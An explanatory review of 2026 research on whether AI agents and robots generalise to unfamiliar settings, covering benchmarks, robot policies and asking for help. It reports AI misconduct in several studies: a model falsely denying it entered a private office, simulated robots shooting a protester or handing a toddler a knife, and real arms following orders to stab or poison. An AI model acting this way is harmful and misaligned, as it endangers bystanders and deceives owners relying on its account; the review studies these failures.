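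People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes to solve them with the number taken by people playing for the first time. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a system for playing these games, explains that a completed level earns 100% if the agent matches the human baseline, up to 115% if it takes fewer actions, and less than 100% if it takes more. An agent that scores 70% may therefore have finished nearly every level, but with more actions than the baseline. Time spent thinking between actions doesn't affect the score.

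In March 2026, frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The same model scored 99.9% with a setup from OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported later scores on the standard setup of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 (*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*) and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted setup. The winner of a separate competition scored 72.56% with an open-source system that runs offline (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

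These scores show that current models can explore an unfamiliar system, work out its rules and use them about as efficiently as people do. According to ARC Prize, quoted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), the notes the model kept in one game recorded the lengths of the moving parts and what each control did. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the system impressive but says the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

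Part of the rise may have come from better vision and spatial reasoning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, when scores were below 1%, cleared every level of all five. The text versions don't match the originals exactly, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result shows that the model could discover rules of this kind when it didn't have to read them from a picture. The paper also found that people had an advantage in efficiency on the original games but not on the text versions.

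Novelty is also easier to handle in ARC-AGI-3 than in most workplaces. The lack of instructions makes it clear that the player has everything to learn, whereas the agent that counted zero errors in the log files searched them as if it already knew how. The game also shows when a level is complete, but that agent got no sign that its count was wrong. Mistakes at work can do more harm, since a bad command can delete someone's files and a bad move in the game only wastes a few actions. Finally, the player can find the game's hidden goal by playing, but an agent can't find out what a client wants from a piece of software just by exploring its environment.

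The strongest model Singh and colleagues tested was GPT-5.5, from April 2026, so the newest models may also be much better at noticing when a familiar terminal has changed. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether they are. A closer test would let an agent master several levels of a game and then change what one control does without telling the agent.

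## How reliable are robots in places they have not seen?

Like the agent that searched the re-encoded log files, a household robot isn't told how a new kitchen differs from the ones it trained in. It may mistake a metal bowl for a plastic one (a failure of perception), pick out the right bowl but drop it (a failure of movement), or recognise that the bowl is metal and microwave it anyway (a failure of judgement). A success rate doesn't distinguish these failures, and a test that only checks whether a bowl ends up in the microwave counts the failure of judgement as a success.

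### Cleaning a stranger's kitchen

VLAs can do housework in homes that were not in their training data. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Physical Intelligence, the company that later developed RECAP. In such homes, the model controlled mobile robots that put dishes in the sink, wiped up spills, made beds and hung up towels. Some jobs lasted 10 to 15 minutes, whereas similar earlier demonstrations in new places typically lasted less than a minute.

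The model makes each decision in two steps. It first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces a burst of movement to carry it out:

*P*(movement, subtask | images, request) = *P*(subtask | images, request) × *P*(movement | images, subtask)

The request doesn't appear in the last factor, so the movement depends only on the subtask and what the robot senses. If the model writes "open the top drawer" when the cutlery belongs in the second one, the arm will open the wrong drawer even if it moves accurately. Splitting the task this way lets the two steps learn from different data. An arm fixed to a laboratory table can supply examples of gripping a plate, while pictures from the web can help the model recognize the drying rack on a counter.

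Black and colleagues argue that nobody could record enough homes to cover every kitchen. They had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in real homes, which supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, laboratory tasks and the web. In a second phase, they added instructions from people who had talked the robot through a job step by step. Their comparisons indicate that the model needed the mixture to cope with new kitchens.

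They call the result a proof of concept, which is fair, because a long chore has many steps that can go wrong. A robot that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete 30 steps without a mistake only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰), so it also has to recover from mistakes.

Language models can also control robots, although they were not built for it. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Claude plays robotics*, using robots that ranged from simple simulated machines to a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot. The model commanded the motors directly in some tests and gave more general instructions in others.

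Precise movement remains difficult for these models. In Anthropic's beach-ball experiment, Claude had trouble steering the ball home, not finding it.

### What small changes do

Most developers of vision-language-action (VLA) models report results on LIBERO, a 2023 set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects start in very slightly different positions, so a policy can score well by repeating memorised movements.

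To check for this, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, on larger changes: altering the colour, texture or size of objects, moving them, rewording the instruction, changing the background and lighting, or changing the task. Each model made 50 attempts per task. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks almost always failed when objects were moved or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5, which succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects, where the other two scored zero.

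When the researchers replaced the bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm closed on the empty space where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". A model that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on failed when given a single instruction to do both.

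These results make some of the better scores hard to interpret. The models did fairly well when Zhou, Xu and colleagues reworded instructions, but rewording doesn't affect a policy that ignores instructions. Similarly, an arm that reaches for a memorized position will succeed with a bottle of any colour, as long as the bottle hasn't been moved.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of change separately in *LIBERO-Plus*. The table shows the percentage of tasks that OpenVLA and an improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, completed after each.

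| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8 | 56.4 |
| Starting position of the robot arm | 3.5 | 31.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 79.5 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 |
| Noise in the camera image | 15.2 | 75.8 |
| Arrangement of objects | 28.5 | 74.2 |
| All changes | 15.6 | 69.6 |

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured success rates on unaltered tasks of 79% for OpenVLA and 98% for OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version. When the tasks were altered, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell much less than OpenVLA's, but the improved model still failed two times out of three when its arm started in a different position.

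Moving the camera can make a robot misjudge distances, an error in perception that can look like clumsy movement. Suppose that in training, a gap of 100 pixels between the gripper and the bottle always meant 20 centimetres. Someone then moves the camera closer, so the same gap means 12 centimetres. A policy that relies on the old relationship will reach 8 centimetres too far, even though it has recognised the bottle. A more precise arm wouldn't help, because the arm has already moved exactly as commanded.

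Models have improved since then. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy that scored 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus in October 2026, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks. It completed 96.2% of the tasks in which the arm started somewhere new and 91.2% of those with reworded instructions. The researchers still consider changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects unsolved. *LoopVLA* (2026) distinguishes such changes to the scene or the robot's view of it from low-level visual changes such as lighting and noise.

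The strongest competitor in the *ΔWAM* comparison, π0.5, scored 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus, although it had failed most of the position and task changes in LIBERO-PRO. These results needn't conflict, because LIBERO-Plus averages over seven kinds of change, several of which leave every object in place. A policy that relies partly on memory can still get a good overall score, so the breakdown by type of change is more useful than the total to someone choosing a robot.

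π0.5 can clean a stranger's kitchen, but in LIBERO tests it can also reach for a bottle that isn't there. The most likely reason is that developers train it further on LIBERO's narrow set of scenes before testing it there. A model can do well on those scenes by memorising them, whereas a model trained in many homes has to use its cameras. The LIBERO results are therefore better evidence of the risks of narrow training than of how π0.5 would do in a real home.

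### Moving when nobody has asked

A robot that makes the same movements for "xxx" as for a real request might also move when it gets no instruction. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested this on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one kitchen layout, so a policy can't tell from the scene which task a person wants. They cite an earlier observation that most other parts of LIBERO have only one task per layout, which lets a policy succeed there without using the instruction.

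In one test, six robot policies ran from the same 200 starting positions, and only the instruction changed. A robot counted as holding still if its arm stayed within 5 centimetres of its starting point, touched nothing and completed no task. With an empty instruction, no policy held still even once. Five of the six often completed a task nobody had requested, such as putting the bowl on the plate.

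The table gives the percentages for each policy. The last two columns show the effect of a safeguard called a gate, described below. The range in the fourth column covers three instructions: an empty one, "do something" and "xxx".

| Policy | Completed the requested task | Completed some task with an empty instruction | Held still with the gate | Completed the requested task with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
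| π0.5 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 66–100 | 73.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, trained by the researchers | 92.5 | 63.0 | 98.5–100 | 91.5 |
| Evo-1 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 100 | 87.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0 | 43.5 | 99–100 | 97.0 |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5 | 30.5 | 96–100 | 95.5 |
| SmolVLA | 75.5 | 2.5 | 100 | 67.5 |

SmolVLA completed almost nothing without an instruction, but its gripper still went to the stove in 198 of 200 runs.

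The instruction affected which task the robot did, but not whether it started. When the instruction described a different task that the robot could do in the same kitchen, the two GR00T versions completed that task 92% and 96% of the time. When Jang and colleagues asked for something impossible, such as eating the cream cheese or painting the cabinet red, both versions always started moving, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of runs.

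Perception and movement were mostly fine here, since the robot found real objects and handled them competently, but it had no step for deciding whether to act. It lacked one because none of its training examples show a case where the right response is to wait. Each example pairs an instruction with a demonstrated action and ends when the task is done, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot is still. This matters in a home, where a speech recogniser could easily drop a command or pick up a sentence meant for somebody else.

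Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. They first put the words "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. This stopped none of the policies, and three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before. SmolVLA's success on real requests fell from 75.5% to 1%. The policies had learned to treat words as a description of a task, so the added rule mostly changed which task they did.

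The gate works better. At the start of a task, it calculates two sets of movements from the same camera images, one for the given instruction and one for an empty instruction, and measures the distance *d* between them. The robot moves only if *d* exceeds a threshold τ. To set τ, the researchers gave the policy the same instruction repeatedly, measured how much its movements varied by chance, and chose a value that 95% of those differences fell below. For their own GR00T version, τ was 1.18, well above the typical distance for "do something" (0.23) and well below that for a real instruction (2.67).

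With π0.5, the gate blocked 22% of real instructions and let through 34% of the runs where the instruction was "xxx". The tasks it often blocked included the one π0.5 tends to do when it has no instruction. This weakness is built into the gate, because asking the robot to do its default task produces nearly the same movements as giving it no instruction.

The third remedy was further training in which 15% of instructions were replaced with blank, neutral or random text, and the correct response to that text was to hold still. In 1,800 runs without a real instruction, the three resulting policies completed no tasks and almost never touched anything, though with two of them the arm often drifted more than 5 centimetres. But the policies had not learned to check whether a request was possible. When the instruction named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, they still completed some other task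 in 66–70% of runs.

### Instructions that contradict the scene

Hou and colleagues studied requests that can't be carried out as stated. They changed LIBERO instructions in four ways to create 1,413 cases, and ran eight VLAs on each from five starting positions. They paired each attempt with one that used the original, valid instruction. The table shows how often the robot completed the original task anyway, averaged over the eight models.

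| Problem with the instruction | Original task completed anyway (%) |
|---|---|
| It contradicts itself | 69.9 |
| It names an object that isn't there | 64.3 |
| It describes a position or relation that is false | 51.0 |
| It asks for something physically impossible | 46.6 |

π0.5 was the least affected overall. It completed 95.0% of the valid tasks and 93.8% of the matching self-contradictory ones.

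Some of these completions may be what a person would want. If someone asks for the bowl to the left of the plate and the only bowl is on the right, a helpful person would probably pick it up. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs found that people often start with an imperfect description and repair it together. But moving a bowl is still wrong when the robot was told to move a vase that isn't there.

A low completion rate doesn't show that a robot has noticed the fault in its instructions. OpenVLA completed only 22.5% of the original tasks under faulty instructions, so the researchers also measured how much closer its gripper moved to the original target, as a percentage of the same measurement in the matching valid attempt. For example, if the gripper gets 38 centimetres closer with a valid instruction and 30 centimetres closer with a faulty one, the ratio is 30/38, or 79%. OpenVLA averaged 76.5%, which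 suggests it was usually still moving toward the object.

They also compared the paths of the gripper:

similarity = exp(−average gap between the paths / 10 cm)

Two paths that are 2 centimetres apart on average have a similarity of exp(−0.2) = 82%. In cases where the robot completed the valid task but failed the faulty one, every model had an average similarity above 65% over the first 20 actions, which corresponds to a gap of about 4 centimetres. Hou and colleagues use the term "Failed Persistence" for cases where the robot pursues the original goal and then fails, for example by missing the grasp. A movement error can therefore hide the fact that the robot wrongly attempted the faulty task, and a developer who improves the robot's grip may find that it carries out more faulty instructions.

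Telling the models to check the instruction first didn't reliably help. The prompt mainly made π0-FAST worse overall. The share of original tasks it completed under faulty instructions fell by 20.8 percentage points, but its success on valid instructions fell by 38.8 points.

### When good answers in text don't carry over

General-purpose language models can explain why a request is impossible or dangerous, which these VLAs have no standard way to do. Language models are also becoming capable enough to replace VLAs in some roles. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2026 studies in which OpenAI's Astra beat the best VLAs at handling objects. The paper itself, from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines whether a model that answers well in writing also behaves well when it controls a robot.

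One study tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written versions, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest current Claude model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had.

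Misread surroundings can make a model with good values do something harmful. The chance of harm has two parts:

*P*(harm) = *P*(misreads scene) × *P*(harm | misreads) + *P*(reads scene correctly) × *P*(harm | reads correctly)

Suppose a model never gives a knife to someone it recognises as a toddler, but fails to recognise the toddler 40% of the time and hands over the knife in three quarters of those cases. It then gives the toddler the knife 30% of the time (0.4 × 0.75). Another model might recognise the toddler every time and still hand over the knife in 30% of cases. The two models have the same score, but the first needs better perception and the second needs better judgement. A written scenario states that the person is a toddler, so it tests only judgement, and a model that does very well on such scenarios can still behave dangerously in a robot.

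The office result is different because better vision alone wouldn't fix it. A flat denial is dishonest if the model knows it went into the office, and overconfident if it only suspects it did. Either way, the model has misjudged what to tell the person, which matters because an owner who wasn't in the room may have to rely on the robot's account.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures and warn that the results don't reflect real-world rates. So the figure of 30 in 100 is not an estimate of how often a household robot running Haiku would give a child a knife when asked. The study does support their narrower conclusion that tests in text alone can substantially overestimate how safely a model will behave in a robot.

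### Unexpected events and dangerous orders

Some failures happen even when the model seems to understand the scene. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) had models control a simulated delivery robot using pictures from its camera. The robot's only task was to deliver a package, but it also had a gun, and something unrelated happened on the way. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs, then continued the delivery. In another scene, the robot came upon a man beating up a worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in two thirds of its 30 runs.

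People disagree about how much force is justified to protect someone from a beating, but almost nobody would accept shooting a protester to deliver a package. Better perception wouldn't have helped in the protester case, because the model had correctly identified what was in its way. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone, so putting a language model in a robot doesn't inevitably lead to this behaviour. The set-up is also artificial, because few delivery companies would arm their robots.

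Models controlling real robots have seldom refused orders that are dangerous in themselves, even though such orders should be easier to recognise. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a September 2026 test by the group Robocurve. The group repeatedly gave five hazardous instructions to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a robot model called MolmoAct2, each controlling a pair of real robot arms. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were divided evenly among the models and tasks, that model refused that task every time. This suggests that refusal depended heavily on the particular request.

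The other 278 trials weren't all successful attacks, because a robot can try to follow a dangerous order and fail, as in Hou and colleagues' tests. Popular AI argues that refusals are too weak a safeguard to rely on and that the machine itself needs limits. For example, engineers can cap an arm's speed and force, and those caps apply whether the model misreads the scene, moves the arm badly or makes a bad decision. But they wouldn't prevent harmful actions that need little speed or force, such as handing a toddler a knife.

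## Does asking for help still work in unfamiliar situations?

A robot in a stranger's kitchen could avoid many mistakes by asking for help, but it first has to notice that it needs help. It usually learns to judge its own uncertainty in the same familiar situations where it learns its other skills, so its judgment is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where it most needs help. For example, it can mistake a chrome-finished plastic bowl for metal and be no less confident than usual.

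### How a guarantee weakens

KnowNo's conformal guarantee holds only if new scenes come from the same source as the calibration scenes. If they don't, what remains of it depends on the total variation distance between the two sources:

*d* = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

*P* and *Q* are the probabilities of each scene, including its right answer, in calibration and in the new place. The distance is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources can give to any event. "The right option is in the prediction set" is one such event, so moving to the new place can lower its probability by at most *d*:

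coverage in the new place ≥ 1 − ε − *d*

Suppose the permitted error rate ε is 0.15, and a quarter of the scenes in a new home are of a kind not included in calibration. Then *d* = 0.25, and the guaranteed coverage drops from 85% to 60%. The 60% figure is for the worst case, in which the robot gets every new scene wrong and those scenes replace only ones it would have got right. If the new scenes replaced old ones at random, coverage would be at least about 64% (0.75 × 0.85), even if the robot got every new scene wrong.

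Long tasks make this worse because KnowNo treats a whole task as one item. If each of five steps has an independent 10% chance of involving a new kind of scene, 41% of tasks (1 − 0.9⁵) contain at least one, and the floor falls to 44%.

Actual coverage can be much higher than the floor, because an unfamiliar scene may lower the model's confidence in every option, which makes the prediction sets larger and leads the agent to ask for help more often. Coverage suffers in scenes where the model is confident but wrong.

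Engineers rarely know *d*. Photographs from two homes differ so much that a program could nearly always tell them apart, which puts *d* for the raw images close to 1 and makes the bound useless. The guarantee depends only on the error scores, which may differ much less between homes. But calculating an error score requires the right answer, so engineers must ask people in the new home to measure this difference. With 20 answered scenes, a measured coverage of 85% would still have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

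Another approach is to calibrate the system in conditions like those it will later face. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person watch a robot's attempts and stop any that looked unsafe. Their system then raises an alarm when the robot's state is close to one in which the person stopped it. Conformal prediction sets the distance that triggers the alarm, so that the alarm misses no more than a chosen share of unsafe attempts. This guarantee assumes that future failures resemble past ones, so the researchers advise starting the recorded attempts from positions typical of later use. If a new kind of danger is far from every recorded failure, the alarm stays off.

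### Recalibrating during the task

Engineers can also let the threshold change as people give feedback. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, do this in a method called ConformalDAgger. The robot predicts its next movement and puts a margin *q* around the prediction. When a person shows the right movement, the robot updates the margin:

new *q* = *q* + (γ / *p*) × (*miss* − α)

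*Miss* is 1 if the person's movement fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise. α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and *p* is the chance of getting feedback at that moment. Without feedback, the margin stays the same.

Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.5 centimetres, and the person gives feedback at every step. A miss widens the margin by 0.45 centimetres and a hit narrows it by 0.05, so nine hits cancel one miss. The robot asks for help when the margin exceeds a limit. If the margin starts at 2 centimetres and the limit is 3, three misses in a row widen the margin to 3.35 and the robot asks. If the person gives feedback only half the time, each adjustment doubles to make up for the steps without feedback.

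This works without any assumption that new situations resemble old ones, but the guarantee concerns the long run. With feedback at every step and a fixed step size, the miss rate over *T* steps differs from α by at most

(*B* + γ) / (γ*T*)

where *B* is the largest possible error. If *B* is 10 centimetres in the example, the bound is 21/*T*. It takes 210 steps to guarantee a miss rate within 10 percentage points of the target, and 2,100 to get within 1 point. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots work for a limited time, and they rely on experiments to show that the method is useful sooner.

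In a test with a real robot arm, the robot had learned to wipe away a drawn line by moving a sponge straight along it. The person helping it then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger's margin widened, and the robot asked for more help and learned the zigzag faster than it did with EnsembleDAgger. EnsembleDAgger can miss this kind of change because its versions of the policy all learned from the same straight wipes and may still predict similar actions. Only the person's method changed, so the test doesn't show how the robot would cope with a new kitchen.

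ConformalDAgger also needs a person to give the robot its first correction without being asked, because a robot with a narrow margin doesn't ask for help. Zhao and colleagues assume a low probability of such a correction at each step. If that probability is 5%, the robot takes 20 steps on average to get its first correction, which may be too late if it switches on the microwave at the fourth step.

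Later work has tried to improve the signal used to decide when to ask for help. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes R2-VLA, which looks up stored demonstrations while it works and trains a separate predictor of when its actions are uncertain. This predictor balanced completing tasks and asking for help better than two simpler signals, the spread of the model's possible actions and the visual distance between the current scene and the stored demonstrations. Visual distance alone is a poor guide, plausibly because a scene can look different without changing what the robot should do. However, the comparison used the simulated LIBERO tasks, and a predictor of uncertainty can itself become unreliable in places unlike those it was trained on.

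### What theory promises an agent that asks

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies the problem with a mathematical model that allows for irreversible mistakes. Most proofs that a learning method works assume that the agent can try everything and recover from its mistakes.

At each step the agent meets a situation *s* and either chooses an action *a* or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(*s*, *a*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the chance of getting through the whole task is the product of the payoffs:

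*P*(no catastrophe) = μ(*s*₁, *a*₁) × μ(*s*₂, *a*₂) × … × μ(*s*_T, *a*_T)

A 99.9% chance of success at each of 1,000 steps gives only about a 37% chance of success at all of them. The agent's regret is how far its result falls short of what the mentor would have achieved in the same situations.

The first result is negative. In general, an agent must either keep asking for help in a fixed share of situations forever or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, because the mentor's policy may be too complicated to learn from a limited number of answers. Suppose the correct action switches between left and right with no pattern across a huge number of situations. Each answer then reveals the correct action in only a few of them. If the agent guesses 10,000 times, is wrong half the time, and has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with each mistake, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is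 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

Their second result gives conditions under which both the regret and the share of steps with questions approach zero as the task gets longer. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes aren't catastrophic. Knowledge must also carry over between similar situations:

|μ(*s*, *m*(*s*)) − μ(*s*, *m*(*s*′))| ≤ *L* × distance(*s*, *s*′)

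Here *m*(*s*) is what the mentor would do in situation *s*, and *L* is a constant. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it must be almost as safe in a nearby one.

Their algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to propose an action. It asks the mentor for help if the mentor hasn't chosen that action in a similar enough situation, and it also asks occasionally at random so that the learning method can improve. The first rule avoids the difficulty with confidence because it depends on how similar the present situation is to ones where the mentor chose that action, rather than on how confident the agent is.

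These conditions are hard for a robot to meet. Distance has to reflect danger, but a metal bowl painted white looks almost the same as a white plastic one. An agent that measures distance by appearance would find a nearby case in which the mentor used the microwave, so it wouldn't ask for help. An engineer could add weight or material to the measure, but only after realising that they matter.

An agent can still ask a great many questions even if the rate at which it asks them falls toward zero. If it divides each of two features into ten ranges, it has 100 combinations to learn about. With six features it has a million, and a camera image contains many thousands of numbers. A robot would need a much more compact description of its surroundings that still preserves whatever makes an action dangerous.

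The guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, so an agent with a careless mentor can meet it and still be careless. It also compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations, so it doesn't penalise an early action that leads the agent into a situation where even the mentor would fail. The theory shows that asking for help can be enough to avoid catastrophe, which wasn't obvious, but nobody can yet check whether its conditions hold in an ordinary home.

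### Stopping when unsure

A 2026 press release from the Technical University of Munich, *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (idw), describes a robot whose vision-language-action model (VLA) is meant to assess whether it can do the task it has been given. If it is unsure, the robot stops and waits. A researcher then works through the movement with it, and the team trains the model further on those situations. Ralf Römer, who leads the work with Angela Schoellig, says this reduces the amount of training by up to 20%.

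Confidence is harder to measure in a vision-language-action model that generates movements by flow matching than in KnowNo, which can read off a probability for each lettered option. In flow matching, a network gradually turns random numbers into a movement, without listing alternatives and their probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to estimate uncertainty without such a list.

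The robot also has to keep what it learns. Ordinary retraining changes the connections that store earlier skills, which can make the robot worse at them. The Munich team instead adds a small extra component, called an adapter, for each new skill, and the system selects the one each task needs. *CLARE* (2026) presents similar adapters for VLAs, and the model itself chooses between them and adds more. But if the robot picks the wrong adapter in an unfamiliar situation, it may fail at something it has already learned.

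A robot that reliably stops would be a clear improvement on the policies Jang and colleagues tested, which kept moving even without an instruction. But the 20% saving in training measures how useful the selected situations were for learning, not how reliably the robot stops. The press release gives no figures for how often the robot stops when it should or how often it carries on and fails, which people near it would need to know.

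### Checking what the robot remembers

Sometimes an agent can resolve its uncertainty by looking again. Zewe (2026), in *Clearing up a robot's fuzzy memory*, gives the example of a robot that must fetch a defibrillator in an emergency but has recorded it as a fire extinguisher. UQ-DAAAM, a system from MIT, looks for such errors before anyone relies on the memory.

Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026), in *Remember with Confidence*, explain how it works. A vision-language model describes each object from three views, and another model turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system then measures how much the descriptions differ. For two descriptions with equal weight, leaving out a tiny constant, the uncertainty score is

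*u* = log(1 − *c*²)

where *c* is their similarity. Two descriptions with a similarity of 0.95 score −2.3, and two with a similarity of 0.3 score −0.1, so more disagreement means a higher score. The full version handles more views and gives extra weight to descriptions that the model generated with low confidence.

If the score is too high, the system takes up to two more views in which the object is large and near the centre of the picture. A language model then merges the descriptions, and it can keep two possibilities if the views are inconclusive. In one case, the system first identified a dark object on a roof as a squirrel, then changed this to a chimney after better views. In another, it recorded an animal sculpture as "a giraffe or a horse".

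With the extra views, 92.3% of the uncertain objects dropped below the uncertainty threshold, compared with 34.2% when the system chose objects by the quality of their pictures. The robot's answers improved much less. Accuracy on descriptive questions rose from 71.1% to 76.1%, and the average error in an object's position fell from about 42 metres to 38. A low uncertainty score means only that the descriptions agree, and a model can make the same mistake from every viewpoint. Given a clear view of a bicycle rack, the model described it as a phone booth.

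A larger share of objects also exceeded the threshold on new data. Zhang and colleagues set it so that a fifth of the objects in a calibration set exceeded it, but in the test recordings the system selected 34.6% of objects for more views. This error is safer because it leads to extra checking, but a shift could just as easily have made the system check too little.

UQ-DAAAM never asks a person for help. A natural extension would be to ask about objects that remain uncertain after the extra views, since people could resolve many of those cases at a glance. Asking only about uncertain objects wouldn't catch the ones that the model consistently gets wrong.

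### Asking for directions

Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Evolve*, tested an agent that asks for help in buildings it hasn't visited and remembers the answers. Their system, EvoLife, uses a language model to control a robot through tools, including *ask_human*. For each place, EvoLife stores the location, pictures, descriptions and any conversation that took place there.

In simulation, a second copy of the same language model acts as the guide. It has access to the agent's location, the target's location and the shortest route between them, but it can reply only in ordinary language, for example by mentioning a landmark. The agent can ask it up to ten questions per task.

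The table shows results on the same 100 tasks, in which the agent follows a written route and has to stop within 3 metres of the destination. For efficiency, a failed trip scores zero, and a successful trip scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the agent took. A successful 12-metre trip therefore scores 83% if the shortest path was 10 metres.

| Model and condition | Success (%) | Efficiency (%) | Questions per task |
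|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, first visit, no questions | 86 | 63.7 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, first visit, with questions | 100 | 82.2 | 1.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra, second visit, no questions | 100 | 93.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, first visit, no questions | 55 | 39.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, first visit, with questions | 98 | 70.8 | 3.21 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, second visit, no questions | 99 | 86.0 | 0 |

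Asking helped the weaker model far more than the stronger one, and the weaker model nearly caught up by asking about twice as many questions. On second visits, the stored experience made further questions unnecessary. But those visits repeated the same tasks, so they show that the agent can remember a trip it has already made, not how well it would use those memories to find a different room.

Many of the useful questions were about whether the agent had arrived. In another test, the researchers ended each trip when the agent first asked this, and GPT-6 Astra's success fell from 100% to 90% on the route tasks and from 100% to 69% on a set of object searches that required stopping within 25 centimetres of an accepted viewpoint. These drops probably overstate the value of the guide's confirmation, since an agent without a guide might have kept looking instead of stopping. Still, a guide that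 knows the exact answer can correct every wrong stop, whereas a passer-by might not know which bedroom door the instruction meant.

The researchers also tried the system on a real robot, on one floor of a building over two days, and all three trips succeeded. The first trip was about 87 metres, from room 625 to a lift, and the robot asked for directions on the way. On the second, it returned to the room, found that somebody had closed the door, and asked a person nearby to open it. On the third, the next morning, it checked which glass office the user meant and found its way back there, although the light had changed.

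### Real people in new places

Few of these tests combined human help with an unfamiliar environment.

| Test | Who helped | What was unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| ConformalDAgger on a robot arm | A person | The person's way of wiping |
| Munich robot | Researchers | Movements the robot was unsure of |
| UQ-DAAAM | Nobody | Outdoor scenes, in existing recordings |
| EvoLife in simulation | A language model with a map | Buildings new to the agent |
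| EvoLife on a real robot | People | One floor of a building, on the first trip |

The EvoLife robot's first trip is the clearest case of asking for help in an unfamiliar situation. On the other two trips, the robot already had a map and memories of the floor, although the closed door was a real change. Three successes are encouraging but can't establish a success rate. Even a robot that failed on a third of its trips would complete three in a row about 30% of the time.

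The robot's questions on those trips were also about things it could easily tell it didn't know or couldn't do. It can see that a door is closed, and if it has never been to the lift, it has good reason to ask the way. But it has no such reason to ask about a metal bowl painted white, and none of these tests measured how often a robot in a new place asks for help when it is about to make that kind of mistake.
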